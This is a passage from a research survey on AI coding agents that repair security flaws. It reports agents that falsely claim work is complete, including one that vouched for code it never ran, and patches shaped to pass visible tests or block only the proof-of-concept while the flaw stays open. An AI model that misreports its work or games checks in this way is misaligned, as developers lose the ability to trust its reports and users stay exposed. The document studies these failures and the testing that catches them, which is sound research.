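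These percentages imply that about 484 of the claims were unfaithful, and that FaithDetector missed about 63 of them and raised about 42 false alarms. In one false alarm, an agent said that installing a project's packages had created a file. The file had not existed before and the installation succeeded, so the human annotators accepted the claim as a normal side effect. FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had looked for the file afterwards. A false alarm like this takes a reviewer a few minutes to check, but a missed unfaithful claim about a security repair could leave the flaw open. The number of misses may also be higher, because the test covers only claims that the annotators had identified and could settle.

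FaithDetector reads records and does not run the delivered code. It might detect that nothing in the portal agent's log supports a claim about the view route, but a validator would have to request the contract as Bob to show that he can still open it.

### Completion claims and admissions

Agents' admissions of unfinished work appear more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build new AI agents from written requirements or to improve existing ones. They compared 61 final reports with the logs, the delivered files and the feedback the coding agents received. Of the 40 reports that said the work was complete, nine conflicted with the records. None of the 21 that admitted partial work or failure did.

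All nine unsupported reports were claims of completion. If the nine had been distributed at random among the 61 reports, this would happen less than 2% of the time. Still, 21 admissions are too few to rule out an error rate of about 10% among them. In four of the nine cases, the agent vouched for code it had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

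The researchers also ran the delivered software on held-out cases, and most of it did badly. They did not treat a failure there as proof of a false report, because an agent that says its program passed two practice cases is still correct if the program fails on six others. The count of unsupported reports therefore greatly understates how often the work fell short. Agents claimed completion in 23 reports on newly built software. Only three of the 50 new builds scored above 50 out of 100, so at least 20 of those reports accompanied software that scored 50 or less, yet the records contradicted only six. Likewise, the portal agent could report truthfully that the PoC fails and every test passes, even though a held-out test of the view route would refute its claim to have fixed the flaw.

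### False reports and honest mistakes

A report is false if the agent's own records contradict it, and an honest mistake if the records seem to support its wrong conclusion. Neither definition depends on the model's intent, and Smyth and colleagues deliberately leave it out of their criterion.

Tools can cause agents to make honest mistakes in their reports. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) is about tool output that misstates what the tool did, for example by omitting that it cut a list of results short. With such a tool, the portal agent might search for code that uses the lookup function, see the download route but not the view route, and report that it had protected every use. A judge who relied on the same log could make the same mistake.

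An agent's own tests can mislead it too. *SecProbe* describes incomplete repairs that go unnoticed because a different check produces the expected refusal. If the portal agent tested the view route without logging in, the server would refuse the request for lack of a login, and the agent could take the refusal as proof that the route checks ownership.

The difference between an honest mistake and a false report matters to anyone trying to improve the agent. Clearer tool output would prevent some honest mistakes, while false reports may call for changes in training. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents for appearing to finish, though they did not test this. The difference doesn't affect the verdict on a patch, because either way Bob can still read Alice's contract and a developer who trusts the report stops looking for the flaw.

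### What a checkable report contains

Yang and colleagues propose that an agent claiming to have finished should state which version of the code the claim covers, under what conditions it checked the claim, what record supports it, and what remains unverified. If the claim is about scope, the agent should also list the files it opened or skipped. The portal agent could have written: "In the delivered version, Bob can no longer download Alice's contract. I replayed the PoC after my last edit, and the output is in the log. I changed only the download route. I have not tested the view route or looked for other code that uses the lookup function." A judge can check each of these sentences, and the last one points to the route that is still vulnerable.

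Yang and colleagues have not tested whether reports like this change what developers accept. They warn that scoring reports only on the absence of false claims would encourage agents to leave things out, so they recommend also penalising reports that omit work the agent did.

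## How many patches that pass the tests leave the flaw in place?

The portal patch blocks the PoC, which covers only the download route, and passes every regression test. The regression tests are no evidence of a repair, because they also passed when Bob could download any contract.

Researchers apply a stricter check to patches that have passed the tests, such as the maintainers' tests, further attacks or a manual review. Between about a fifth and a half of these patches then fail, depending on the study and the agent. Some of the failing patches do close the flaw but break something else.

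### A crash fixed at the cost of a feature

*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a flaw in the PHP programming language. PHP's range() function builds a list between two endpoints, so range(1, 3) returns 1, 2 and 3. The endpoints can also be letters, which the function reads as strings of text. PHP gives each type of value a number: 5 for a decimal number, 6 for a string and 7 for an array. The function added the type numbers of the two endpoints and assumed both were strings unless the sum was below 12. But a decimal number and an array also add up to 12, so the function could mistake the decimal number for a string and crash when it tried to read it.

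The maintainers' patch checks the two types separately and treats mixed endpoints as numbers. A patch from an automated repair system adds a check just before the function reads the text, and returns an error unless both endpoints are strings. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing suite of about 18,700 tests. With their fix, the maintainers added a test that calls range(9.9, '0') and checks that it returns the ten numbers from 9.9 down to 0.9, because PHP should convert the string '0' to a number. Their patch passes this test, but the automated patch fails it by returning an error.

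*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) uses the same example but gives the crashing call as range(9.9, []), with an empty array as the second endpoint. According to the title of the maintainers' test, the call that crashed the old program was range(9.9, '0'). If the title is right, the old test suite could not have included a passing test of that call.

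On either account, the automated patch stops the function from reading a number as text. It fails the maintainer test because it rejects a call that PHP should accept, so failing such a test does not prove that the flaw is still there.

### A crash fixed on one path only

Another flaw in mruby, a Ruby interpreter, shows the opposite failure. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that mruby's compiler passes up to 14 arguments to a method separately but packs 15 or more into an array. In one kind of assignment, the compiler used the wrong limit and passed 15 arguments separately. Because there were 15, the part of mruby that runs the compiled code read the first argument as if it were the array.

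The developers corrected the limit in the compiler. A coding agent left the compiler unchanged and, at the point of the crash, added a check that the first argument is an array. This stopped the PoC, which replaced part of a string. Replacing part of an array uses a different routine that lacks the check, so the program still reads memory out of bounds there. Even where the check runs, it passes if the first argument is an array, and the method then silently works with the wrong data.

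### Patches that fail the maintainer tests

Le and colleagues measured how often maintainer tests reject patches that stop the crash. They collected 112 past security bugs from 84 open-source projects, with 25 in C or C++, 62 in Go and 25 in Rust. They included a bug only if the developers had added a test with their fix and that fix passed every check.

In the main comparison, the agent received a description of the bug and instructions for building and testing the project, but not the PoC. The researchers then compiled the patched program and ran the PoC ten times, because some flaws crash a program only occasionally. Next they ran the regression tests, first alone and then with the maintainer tests added. They tested three generations of Anthropic's Claude models this way.

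| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the regression tests | Passed the maintainer tests | Crash-stopping patches that failed the maintainer tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 of 87 (43.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 of 95 (43.2%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 of 101 (32.7%) |

With Opus 4.7, the agent stopped the crash for 101 of the 112 bugs, but 33 of those patches, about a third, failed the maintainer tests. Up to six of the 33 may also have failed a regression test. Among patches that passed both usual checks, stopping the crash and passing the regression tests, between 28% and 33% failed the maintainer tests. A few of the failed patches may be correct, because a maintainer test can reject a correct patch that works differently from the maintainer's fix.

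From Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, the maintainer-test rate rose by 16.9 percentage points and the crash-stopping rate by 12.5. Le and colleagues write that the maintainer-test rate improved "much more slowly" than the crash-stopping rate, which is true of the step from Sonnet 4.0 to Sonnet 4.5 but not of the whole series. The gap between the two rates may be closing, but one run per model on 112 bugs is too little data to be sure.

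The failure rate also varied by programming language. With Sonnet 4.0, 14 of the 23 C and C++ patches that stopped the crash failed the maintainer tests, compared with 17 of 43 for Go and 7 of 21 for Rust. One possible reason is that the C and C++ bug reports included a crash trace, which may have led the agent to focus on where the crash happened rather than its cause.

In another experiment with Sonnet 4.0, the researchers gave the agent the PoCs for the Go bugs as readable source code. The number of patches that stopped the crash rose from 43 to 59 out of 62, but the number that passed the maintainer tests rose only from 26 to 30. The share of crash-stopping patches that failed the maintainer tests therefore rose from 40% to 49%. An agent that can read the PoC can write a patch that blocks only that input, so a blocked PoC is weaker evidence that the flaw is fixed. For C and C++, where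 most PoCs were opaque data files, giving the agent the PoC changed neither rate.

Yu and colleagues had already applied maintainer tests to 209 flaws in 20 C and C++ projects. Shi and Xing, two of those colleagues, also worked on the later study, so the two results are not fully independent. Yu's team calls these tests PoC+ tests because developers often derive them from the PoC and add what the program should do with the input. The PHP test, for example, lists the ten expected numbers. Other PoC+ tests inspect the program's state partway through a run or contain their own checks.

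Yu and colleagues used PoC+ tests to re-evaluate three repair systems: PatchAgent, San2Patch and SWE-agent. More than 40% of the patches that had stopped the PoC and passed the existing tests failed the new tests. From these failures, they identified three weaknesses in the systems: misjudging the root cause, breaking the program's specification, and missing what the developers intended. Patches based on a misjudged root cause are the most likely to leave the flaw open.

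Over 70% of the patches that passed the PoC+ tests behaved in the same way as the developers' own patches, and the rest had problems such as slow performance or needless complexity. Passing these tests is therefore much better evidence of a fix than blocking the PoC.

### Flaws whose cause lies away from the crash

Shen and colleagues first tested Codex with the model GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-bench, an existing benchmark of 300 C and C++ repair tasks. Codex passed the benchmark's own checks on 97.3% of them. In 92 of these tasks, the developers had repaired the flaw outside the crash stack, the chain of functions active when the program crashed. In 64% of those 92, Codex changed a function on the crash stack and still stopped the PoC.

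The researchers then built PatchBench, a set of 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects in which the proper repair always lies outside the crash stack. They tested each patch with the original PoC, then with other crashing inputs from a fuzzer. They also ran harmless inputs and the project's unit tests, and compared the program's output with that of a reference repair they had reviewed by hand.

On average, the 11 agents stopped the PoC in 83.1% of tasks but passed all the checks in only 45.3%. About 45% of the patches that stopped the PoC failed a stricter check, so scoring by the PoC alone inflated the solve rate by a factor of 1.83.

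The best three agents stopped the original PoC in over 97% of tasks. They succeeded in only 75% to 82% of tasks with the additional crashing inputs, and in about half with the behaviour checks. The behaviour checks rejected more of their patches than the additional inputs did, but a change in behaviour can also be a sign that the underlying defect remains, as when the patched mruby worked with the wrong data.

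The factor of 1.83 probably overstates the inflation for ordinary flaws, because Shen and colleagues chose cases where it is tempting to add a guard at the crash site but the real repair is elsewhere. Sixty-seven of the tasks were not solved by any agent.

### A manual review of 630 patches

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports a manual review of agents' patches by researchers at Georgia Tech. They tested ten combinations of coding tool and model, in the latest versions as of February 2026, on 63 flaws written for the final of the AI Cyber Challenge. The flaws were in 24 C or Java projects.

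Each agent received the PoC and the crash log and had up to three attempts. If a patch failed to compile, failed a test or did not stop the crash, the agent saw the error and could try again. The researchers then read all 630 resulting patches and had a second reviewer check 456 of them.

They classed 145 patches (23%) as semantically incorrect, meaning the patches passed every automatic check but either did not fix the flaw correctly or changed the program's intended behavior. The share of valid patches ranged from about 57% for the weakest setup to about 71% for the best. These figures imply that between 6% and 20% of all patches failed the automatic checks, and that between 24% and 29% of those that passed were wrong.

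An earlier study tested Claude Code with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same 63 flaws. Claude Code produced valid patches for 33 of them (52%), and about 38% of its passing patches were wrong. That error rate was about 20% for the best setups of 2026 and about 40% for the weakest. More of the weakest setup's patches passed than in 2025, but those that passed were no more trustworthy. Team Atlanta ran each setup only once, so small differences between setups mean little.

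The researchers sorted the 145 incorrect patches by cause and gave some patches more than one label.

| Problem | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed or broken functionality | 55 | A correct check also makes the function return early and skip later steps |
| Symptom fixed, not the cause | 38 | The patch enlarges a buffer but leaves the miscalculated length |
| Guard too weak or incomplete | 28 | A size limit still allows huge memory allocations |
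| Wrong function or data type | 15 | The patch trusts a packet length that the attacker controls |
| Unsuitable defence | 15 | The patch restricts a dangerous lookup feature that should be off |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 | The repair is reasonable but imperfect |

The four problems in the middle of the table concern the repair of the flaw itself. Between 86 and 96 patches had at least one of them, depending on how the labels overlap. That is roughly 15% to 19% of the patches that passed the automatic checks. This is probably the best available estimate of how many passing patches leave a flaw at least partly open, though it could be somewhat too high because some symptom fixes are adequate repairs. TechRadar's *Shock horror* reports a much higher figure from the password-manager company 1Password, which found that 49.3% of 6,080 patches left an attack route open, but those patches covered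 only six flaws.

Team Atlanta also gave a model several patches for the same flaw that had all passed the automatic checks, and asked it to pick the best. On flaws where at least one patch was incorrect, its picks matched or beat the best single agent's results. Comparing the patches evidently revealed differences that the checks had missed.

### Insecure code in new features

Tests written for normal use miss flaws in new code too. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 186 Python tasks from their SusVibes benchmark. Each task was based on a feature that a programmer had built insecurely and a later change had fixed. The researchers removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description that gave no security guidance. They scored the result with functional tests and with security tests taken from the later fix. They checked every security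 test by hand and revised those that would have rejected a secure solution because it worked differently from the fix.

The best-performing setup, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, passed the functional tests in 57% of tasks but passed both the functional and security tests in only 11.8%, so 79.3% of its working solutions were vulnerable. Across all 12 setups, the average share of secure solutions was below 10%. Zhao and colleagues report in their conference slides that hints about the type of weakness raised the secure share by only about three percentage points and lowered the functional share by as much as seven.

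These agents were building features. Nobody had told them about a vulnerability or given them a PoC, so their failures are weak evidence of how well they would repair a known flaw. Zhao and colleagues' task selection also raises the rate. They kept a task only if the programmer's original, insecure version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, so every set of functional tests was certain to miss at least one real flaw. The model, Claude 4 Sonnet, is also old, the earliest of the three that Le and colleagues compared.

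### A patch bypassed in under a second

A flaw in LiteLLM, software that companies use to connect their systems to various AI models, shows what a false acceptance can mean. According to the security company Action1's *CVE-2026-42271*, anyone with a valid key, including a low-privilege user, could make the server run commands of their choice. This was possible because the endpoints for testing connections to outside tools accepted a complete configuration from the user, including a command to start.

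The Swedish trade site etn.se reports that researchers at the security company TrendAI reported a vulnerability to LiteLLM's developers and later examined the update meant to fix it. They got around the patch in less than a second and could still exploit the flaw. The project's version history showed that someone had used AI to write the patch. TrendAI's explanation is that language models tend to start from common, well-documented fixes for a type of flaw, which may stop one attack without removing the cause.

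TrendAI found 4,459 LiteLLM installations reachable from the internet. About 65% ran a version older than the patch, and the rest were not fully protected either. Attackers had tried to use the flaw against TrendAI's honeypots (decoy servers that record attacks) to steal login details for cloud services.

One case cannot show that AI makes bad patches more likely. Human developers also write incomplete fixes, and the version history doesn't show how much of the mistake came from the model and how much from the people who accepted its work. But the case shows how wrongly judging a flaw fixed can mislead others, since administrators who installed the update had every reason to think they were safe.

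### Why the rates cannot be pooled

The table shows what each study tested. The last column gives the share of patches (for Zhao and colleagues, working features) that passed the first checks but failed the stricter one.

| Study | Languages | Flaws or tasks | Agents and models | Stricter check | Failed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | C/C++, Go, Rust | 112 past security bugs | OpenCode with Claude Opus 4.7 | Maintainer tests | 33% |
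| Yu and colleagues | C/C++ | 209 past flaws, mostly memory errors and failed internal checks | PatchAgent, San2Patch, SWE-agent | Maintainer tests | Over 40% |
| Shen and colleagues | C/C++ | 213 flaws with a cause away from the crash | 11 agents, including Codex and Claude Code | More attacks and behaviour checks | 45% on average |
| Team Atlanta | C, Java | 63 flaws written for a competition | 10 setups from February 2026 | Manual review | About 20% to 40% |
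| Zhao and colleagues | Python | 186 new features | SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | Security tests | 79% |

An average of these rates would not describe any real set of patches, because the studies used different first checks and gave the agents different information. Le and colleagues and Shen and colleagues started from all patches that stopped the PoC, while Yu and colleagues and Team Atlanta also required the patches to pass the existing tests. Team Atlanta gave the agents the PoC, whereas Le and colleagues withheld it in their main comparison. The Go experiment by Le and colleagues shows that whether agents have the PoC can change the rate considerably.

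The stricter checks also cover different faults. A maintainer test may reject the PHP patch even though it closes the flaw, but accept a patch that leaves open a path to the flaw that the developers never tested. Human reviewers could notice that path, but they sometimes disagree about whether a repair is good enough.

Comparisons within a single study are more reliable because the flaws and the checks stay the same. Le and colleagues and Team Atlanta both found that newer models produced more correct patches, but even the best results in each study included many wrong patches that passed the usual checks.

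All four repair studies rely mainly on flaws that crash a program or trigger an automatic memory check. The bugs that Le and colleagues collected include some logic errors, but permission flaws like the portal's, which cause no crash, are largely missing from this evidence.

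## Can better tests close the gap?

The portal patch passes the usual checks because none of them has Bob request a view. Several stronger methods exist, but each detects only some failures.

### Held-out security tests

An agent can shape its patch to fit any test it can read or run, but not a held-out security test, which it never sees. Gatti Pinheiro (2026), in *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*, used such tests to score five models on 20 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in 18 Python projects. He had planned to use the maintainers' tests, but many fixes came without any, so he had Claude Sonnet write tests from each flaw's published description, the vulnerable code and the maintainers' fix. He then checked that each test failed on the vulnerable version and passed on the fixed one.

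One of the flaws was in JupyterHub, a server for shared programming notebooks. Its protection against cross-site request forgery wrongly exempted one kind of request. GPT-5.4-mini found the right file but removed the wrong exemption, so the attack still worked. The patch passed every regression test but failed the held-out test. Gatti Pinheiro saw a similar pattern across several flaws: the agent made sensible edits, ran the tests it could see, and stopped when they passed.

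A held-out test in which Bob requests a view would expose the portal's open route, but only if somebody thinks to write it.

### The two-sided check

A PoC can also stop working for reasons unrelated to the patch. Bob's script would fail if the test server didn't start or someone had changed his password. The two-sided check guards against this by running the PoC three times. It should work on the original code, fail once the patch is in place, and work again when the patch is reverted.

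*The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system that includes this check. The system searches programs for flaws that resemble old ones, writes its own PoCs and then proposes patches. It particularly needs the check because nobody has tried its PoCs or test environments before. If Bob's password changed after the first run, the script would still fail after the revert, and the judge would know that the failure on the patched code was not evidence that the patch worked.

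Wu and colleagues say the check also prevents a broken build from passing as a repair, but it does so only if something other than the patch broke the build. If the patch itself stops the portal from compiling, the PoC fails with the patch and works without it, just as it would after a real repair. The judge must therefore also confirm that the patched program starts and answers ordinary requests.

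*P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) gives every attack one of three outcomes: it worked, the program blocked it, or the run was inconclusive. Build failures, timeouts and missing test programs make a run inconclusive, and the patch gets no credit for it.

Even with this addition, the two-sided check covers only one attack. The portal patch passes because Bob's download works, fails and works again as it should, even though the view route stays open throughout. A patch that deleted the download feature would also pass.

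### Fuzzing around the PoC

Fuzzing tries many variations of the PoC. It can catch a guard that is too narrow, such as a size limit that stops the original malformed file but not a slightly different one. It caught many such patches in the benchmark by Shen and colleagues.

Wu and colleagues point out that this kind of testing has to reach the vulnerable behaviour and detect it. A memory error often crashes the program or sets off a memory checker, but a command injection or a forbidden file access can look like normal operation unless somebody has written a check for it.

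To test the portal, a fuzzer would need a rule such as "Bob must never receive a document he isn't allowed to open". It could then try thousands of document numbers, but if it changed only the number, it would never try viewing a document instead of downloading it. Fuzzing also misses some defects that do cause crashes, which is why Wang and colleagues still found symptom fixes among the patches that had passed fuzzing.

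### Comparison with the upstream fix

For an old flaw, researchers can compare the agent's patch with the upstream fix, which the project's developers released. Running the same inputs through both repaired programs is more useful than comparing the text of the patches, because two correct repairs can look quite different. Harmless inputs can show that the agent's patch broke a feature, and attacks can show that it left open a path that the developers closed.

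This comparison cannot detect a gap that both patches share. Iranmanesh and colleagues give an example from plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. If an archive contained a file named "../escape.txt", the library would write it outside the folder the user had chosen. In 2016 the developers added a check that the file's full path starts with that folder's path.

The check compares characters and ignores where a folder name ends. If the chosen folder is /tmp/x/target, a file in /tmp/x/target_EVIL passes because its path starts with the same characters. The developers fixed this more than nine years later by adding a separator to the end of the folder's path before comparing the paths. Until then, an agent's patch with the same faulty check would have matched the upstream fix on every input.

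A patch can also behave differently from the upstream fix because it is better. In 2016, a patch that rejected target_EVIL would have improved on the developers' version, which did not reject it.

### New attacks on each patch

An attacker who can read the patch has an advantage over any fixed set of tests. P2Patch, the system that Iranmanesh and colleagues built, therefore treats every patch as a new target. It works in five steps:

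1. An agent called the exploiter receives a description of the flaw and writes a PoC that works on the original program. It gets three attempts.
2. A second agent, the patcher, changes the code until the PoC fails.
3. The exploiter studies the patched program and looks for a bypass, a different attack that still exploits the same flaw.
4. If the bypass works, the patcher must block it along with the original PoC. The system then returns to step 3, for up to four rounds of attack.
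5. The system replays all the attacks and runs the project's tests, and two people review the final patch.

A separate program runs the attacks and records the outcomes, so neither agent decides whether it has succeeded. The program also reverses any change the exploiter makes to the product's code or the patcher makes to the attacks. Otherwise the exploiter could introduce a flaw and then report it, and the patcher could delete the PoC instead of fixing the flaw.

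In the portal, the exploiter would read the new download check, notice that the view route lacks one, and have Bob view the contract. The patcher would then have to block that request too.

Iranmanesh and colleagues tested the system on 101 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, 60 in Java projects and 41 in C or C++. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, for both roles. The agents received the type of weakness and the suspected path through the code, but not the upstream fix or any published exploit.

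In 41 of the 101 runs (41%), the exploiter found a bypass for a patch that had already blocked the original PoC. It found 68 bypasses in total, including three or more in each of eight runs. The patches had not yet gone through the regression tests or the human review when the exploiter first bypassed them, so 41% is not the failure rate of patches that pass all the usual checks.

The system rejects a bypass that merely repeats an earlier command, but it doesn't verify that the attack is different. Iranmanesh and colleagues therefore call 41% an upper bound on the share of runs with a distinct bypass. This hardly matters for judging the patch, because the flaw is still there if the old attack works again in a new encoding.

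The exploiter kept succeeding in later rounds. It found a bypass in 41% of the runs that entered the first round, 37% in the second, 53% in the third and 50% in the fourth. Only 15 runs reached the third round and eight the fourth, so the last two rates are rough. Four runs ended with a new bypass in the last round allowed, and more attacks might well have followed if those runs had continued.

Across four models from different companies, the share of runs with a bypass ranged from 31% to 47%. These differences are hard to interpret because each model acted as both patch writer and attacker. A low rate could mean that the model writes good patches or that it is a poor attacker.

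### Two measures of coverage

The bypasses show that many first patches were inadequate, but not that the final ones were better. To measure that, Iranmanesh and colleagues used 390 held-out attacks, which people wrote by hand and neither agent saw. For each vulnerability they calculated

$$C = \frac{B}{B+R},$$

where $B$ is the number of attacks that the patched program blocked and $R$ is the number that still worked. Inconclusive runs count in neither. They then averaged $C$ over the vulnerabilities and gave a score of zero wherever the system produced no acceptable patch.

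This average was calculated separately for two groups of attacks. Fix-closed coverage uses 324 attacks that work on the original program but are blocked by the upstream fix. Residual coverage uses 66 attacks that work both on the original program and after the upstream fix, as the target_EVIL attack does. Only 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities have such residual attacks.

| Repair method | Fix-closed coverage | Residual coverage |
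|---|---|---|
| One pass, from the description of the flaw | 0.781 | 0.421 |
| The same, with a PoC that the patch must block | 0.809 | 0.471 |
| The same, with up to four rounds of new attacks | 0.847 | 0.625 |

For the average vulnerability, the full system raised the share of fix-closed attacks blocked from 78.1% to 84.7% and the share of residual attacks blocked from 42.1% to 62.5%. By definition, the upstream fixes block all fix-closed attacks and no residual ones. The agents' patches therefore stopped many attacks that the developers had missed, though they let through some that the developers had blocked.

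Most of the improvement came from the rounds of new attacks, and only that part was statistically significant. They raised fix-closed coverage for ten vulnerabilities and residual coverage for seven, and lowered neither for any. Most of the benefit came in the first two rounds. The full system cost $2.09 per vulnerability on average, compared with $0.45 for one pass.

Iranmanesh and colleagues also used the held-out attacks to score patches from LoopRepair, an earlier repair system. LoopRepair had accepted patches for 30 of 40 vulnerabilities because each patch stopped one crashing input. Of the 29 patches the researchers could score, 10 blocked every fix-closed attack, six blocked some and 13 blocked none.

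Residual attacks need more caution, because no upstream fix confirms that the developers would regard them as flaws. However, developers eventually closed 14 of the gaps, typically about two years after the original fix. Another nine were still open in August 2026, and Iranmanesh and colleagues reported them to the projects. They warn that an open gap isn't always exploitable, since an attacker may have no way to reach the code.

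### How to test a test suite

A test suite may itself be badly written. The basic check, which Gatti Pinheiro used, is that the tests should fail on the vulnerable version and pass on the fixed one. This shows that the suite can distinguish those two versions, but not that its tests would fail on a partial fix.

*SecProbe* tests its suites more thoroughly. It generates small software projects with planted flaws, along with a secure reference version of each project. Before releasing a task, it puts known weaknesses back into the reference and confirms that the grader, the program that scores patches, detects every one. For the portal, this would mean taking a fully repaired version, removing only the ownership check on views, and running the tests. If every test still passed, the suite could not detect the portal agent's mistake.

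The grader awards up to 100 points, and a task must meet four thresholds:

- The secure reference scores exactly 100.
- Every version of the reference with a planted weakness scores at most 80.
- The vulnerable project that the agent will receive passes the functional tests and scores between 15 and 75.
- Security requirements carry at least half of the points.

If the reference repair scores below 100, the suite is rejecting a repair known to be good. A score above 80 for a patch with a planted weakness shows that the suite misses the weakness or barely penalises it. An agent succeeds only with a perfect score, so its patch would fail even if a weakness lowered the score by a single point. The stricter limit of 80 matters for the average scores that *SecProbe* also reports, because it ensures that each planted weakness lowers the score by at least 20 points.

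The thresholds for the vulnerable project ensure that it works normally but has enough flaws to be worth repairing. If a task misses a threshold, the framework can revise it for up to ten rounds but may not weaken the tests to make the task pass. It discards tasks that still fail.

These checks cover only the weaknesses that someone thought to plant. *SecProbe* uses the same model, GPT-5.6-Luna, for the agents that design the flaws and the agents that write the tests, so both may miss the same attack. Of 100 patches that passed the tests, a security expert judged eight to be incomplete. The expert reviewed only patches on which two model-generated ratings disagreed strongly, so there may have been more.

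### Correct fixes that fail the tests

A test suite that is too strict rejects some correct fixes. A team may then discard a good repair, and a benchmark will understate what a model can do. Le and colleagues add that when developers use benchmark results for training, the model learns from a false rejection to avoid something it did correctly.

None of the thresholds in *SecProbe* would expose a test that accepts only one kind of repair, because the reference repair is the only correct one the grader must accept. The paper's human reviewers considered whether the tests would accept complete alternative repairs, and rated the graders highly. But judging how a test would treat another repair is harder than running the test on that repair.

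Gatti Pinheiro discovered this problem after publishing his results. Five of his security tests rejected valid fixes that worked differently from the maintainers' own, even though the tests had behaved correctly on both the vulnerable and the fixed versions. He corrected the tests on 28 May 2026 and recalculated the scores. Each model's solve rate rose by 3 to 7 percentage points, or about two to four more solved runs out of 60. The models' ranking stayed the same, but some differences between OpenAI's models and Poolside's became statistically significant.

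Zhao and colleagues found the same fault in their SusVibes benchmark, where 6.5% of the security tests depended on the developers' own implementation. In the portal, a test might require the server to return the error "forbidden" to Bob. A patch that returned "not found" would protect Alice's contract just as well, but it would fail the test. One way to find such tests is to write several correct repairs and run the suite on all of them. For the portal, one repair could check ownership in the shared lookup function and another could check it in each route separately.

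A correct fix can also be marked as a failure before any test runs. Le and colleagues describe an agent that properly repaired a flaw in Fiber, a web framework for the Go language. The agent then extended an existing test to cover the repair, as instructed, but the maintainers had changed the same test in their own fix. When the evaluation program tried to insert the maintainers' version, the edits conflicted, and the program recorded a failed repair without ever running the maintainers' test.

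Le and colleagues saw such clashes in as many as 32% of cases in one complete run on their 112 bugs. That figure doesn't measure how often a correct fix lost credit. Their solution is to restore the original test files before adding the maintainers' versions. They also recommend reporting a failed insertion as an evaluation error, separately from a failed test.

An error in the test script can make it reject every possible patch. Iranmanesh and colleagues found that the script for one bug in coreutils, a collection of basic command-line tools, required a fixed number of test failures. In their environment, even the unpatched program produced a different number, so the script would have rejected any repair, and they excluded the bug from that comparison. P2Patch avoids this problem in its own regression checks by also running the tests on the original program and counting only new failures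 against the patch.

### What a failed search leaves open

One attack that works on the delivered code proves the patch has failed, as long as the attack exploits the reported flaw and the test environment is sound. When a search finds no attack, the patch may be complete or the search may have been too weak. Iranmanesh and colleagues therefore don't claim that P2Patch proves a repair complete. The exploiter has a limited budget, and the held-out attacks cover only the paths people thought of. The search can also end early, because P2Patch stops attacking as soon as the exploiter proposes no bypass or one that doesn't work.

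A failed search for a bypass can be misleading. Hutool, a collection of Java tools, had a flaw in unpacking archives much like the one in plexus-utils. The original PoC led the patcher to protect only one path. The exploiter then found no bypass, so the patcher never had to widen its repair. The final patch blocked one of the five fix-closed attacks, while the patch written in a single pass without any PoC had blocked four.

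Hutool was not the only such case. For at least six vulnerabilities, the exploiter found no bypass, but a held-out attack that the upstream fix blocks still worked. Of the 98 final patches that passed the automatic checks and human review, 22 left at least one such attack open. The other 76 blocked every such attack, but a different attack could still defeat them.

How much a failed search rules out depends on what the searcher tried. A judge learns very little about the portal from the statement "No attack succeeded." The judge can rule out much more if the record shows that Bob requested Alice's contract through every route that returns a document, and that the server refused him each time while Alice could still open it.

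## How does a separate validator check a claim against the code?

A separate validator can produce that kind of record by taking one claim about a patch, looking in the delivered code for evidence against it, and reporting what it found and where. Checking such a claim is harder than showing that a flaw exists. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, point out that a repair, unlike a working exploit, doesn't come with its own proof.

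### Six steps, applied to the portal

Suppose a validator has to check the portal agent's claim "I fixed the flaw". It can work in six steps:

1. Restate the claim so that one observation could prove it false.
2. Find every path to the flaw.
3. Check each path in the final code.
4. Look for new flaws and for changes in behaviour.
5. Cite a file and line, or a command and its output, for every finding.
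6. Answer yes, no or unknown.

"I fixed the flaw" is hard to prove false because the agent might mean only that the proof-of-concept exploit fails. "The patch adds an ownership check" is precise, but it can be true even if the flaw remains. A better restatement is "In the delivered version, a user who does not own a document cannot get its contents from the server." A request that returns Alice's contract to Bob, who doesn't own it, would prove this false. The restatement also specifies the version, so the validator can't rely on a test of an earlier one, and states the access rule, so the company can correct the rule if it is wrong.

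The validator should start from the unsafe operation, which in the portal is the shared lookup function, and search the whole repository for code that calls it. This search finds both the download route and the view route. If the validator started from the patch instead, it would find the new check in the download route and have no reason to look further, so it could miss the view route. The validator should also search for code that reads the stored files without calling the lookup function, though the portal has none.

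Next, the validator follows a request through each route in the delivered code. In the download route, the ownership check comes before the server sends the file. In the view route, the server sends whatever the lookup function returns. The validator then logs in as Bob, requests Alice's contract through the view route, and gets it. The validator makes this request because the check missing from the view route might be somewhere else, such as in a filter that handles every request before it reaches a route.

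New flaws and changed behaviour need claims of their own. The validator's record might look like this, with invented line numbers:

| Claim about the delivered version | Evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A user who does not own a document cannot get its contents | routes.py, line 58: the view route sends the file without an ownership check. Bob requested Alice's contract and received it | No |
| The patch adds no new flaw | routes.py, lines 41 to 43: the only change is a check that refuses the request before the server reads the file | Yes |
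| Owners can still open their documents | Alice downloaded and viewed her contract, and every regression test passed | Yes |

The citations let a developer confirm each finding in a minute or two. Language models sometimes cite a line that does not exist or that contains something else. A simple program can catch these errors by checking that the quoted code appears at the cited line of the delivered version.

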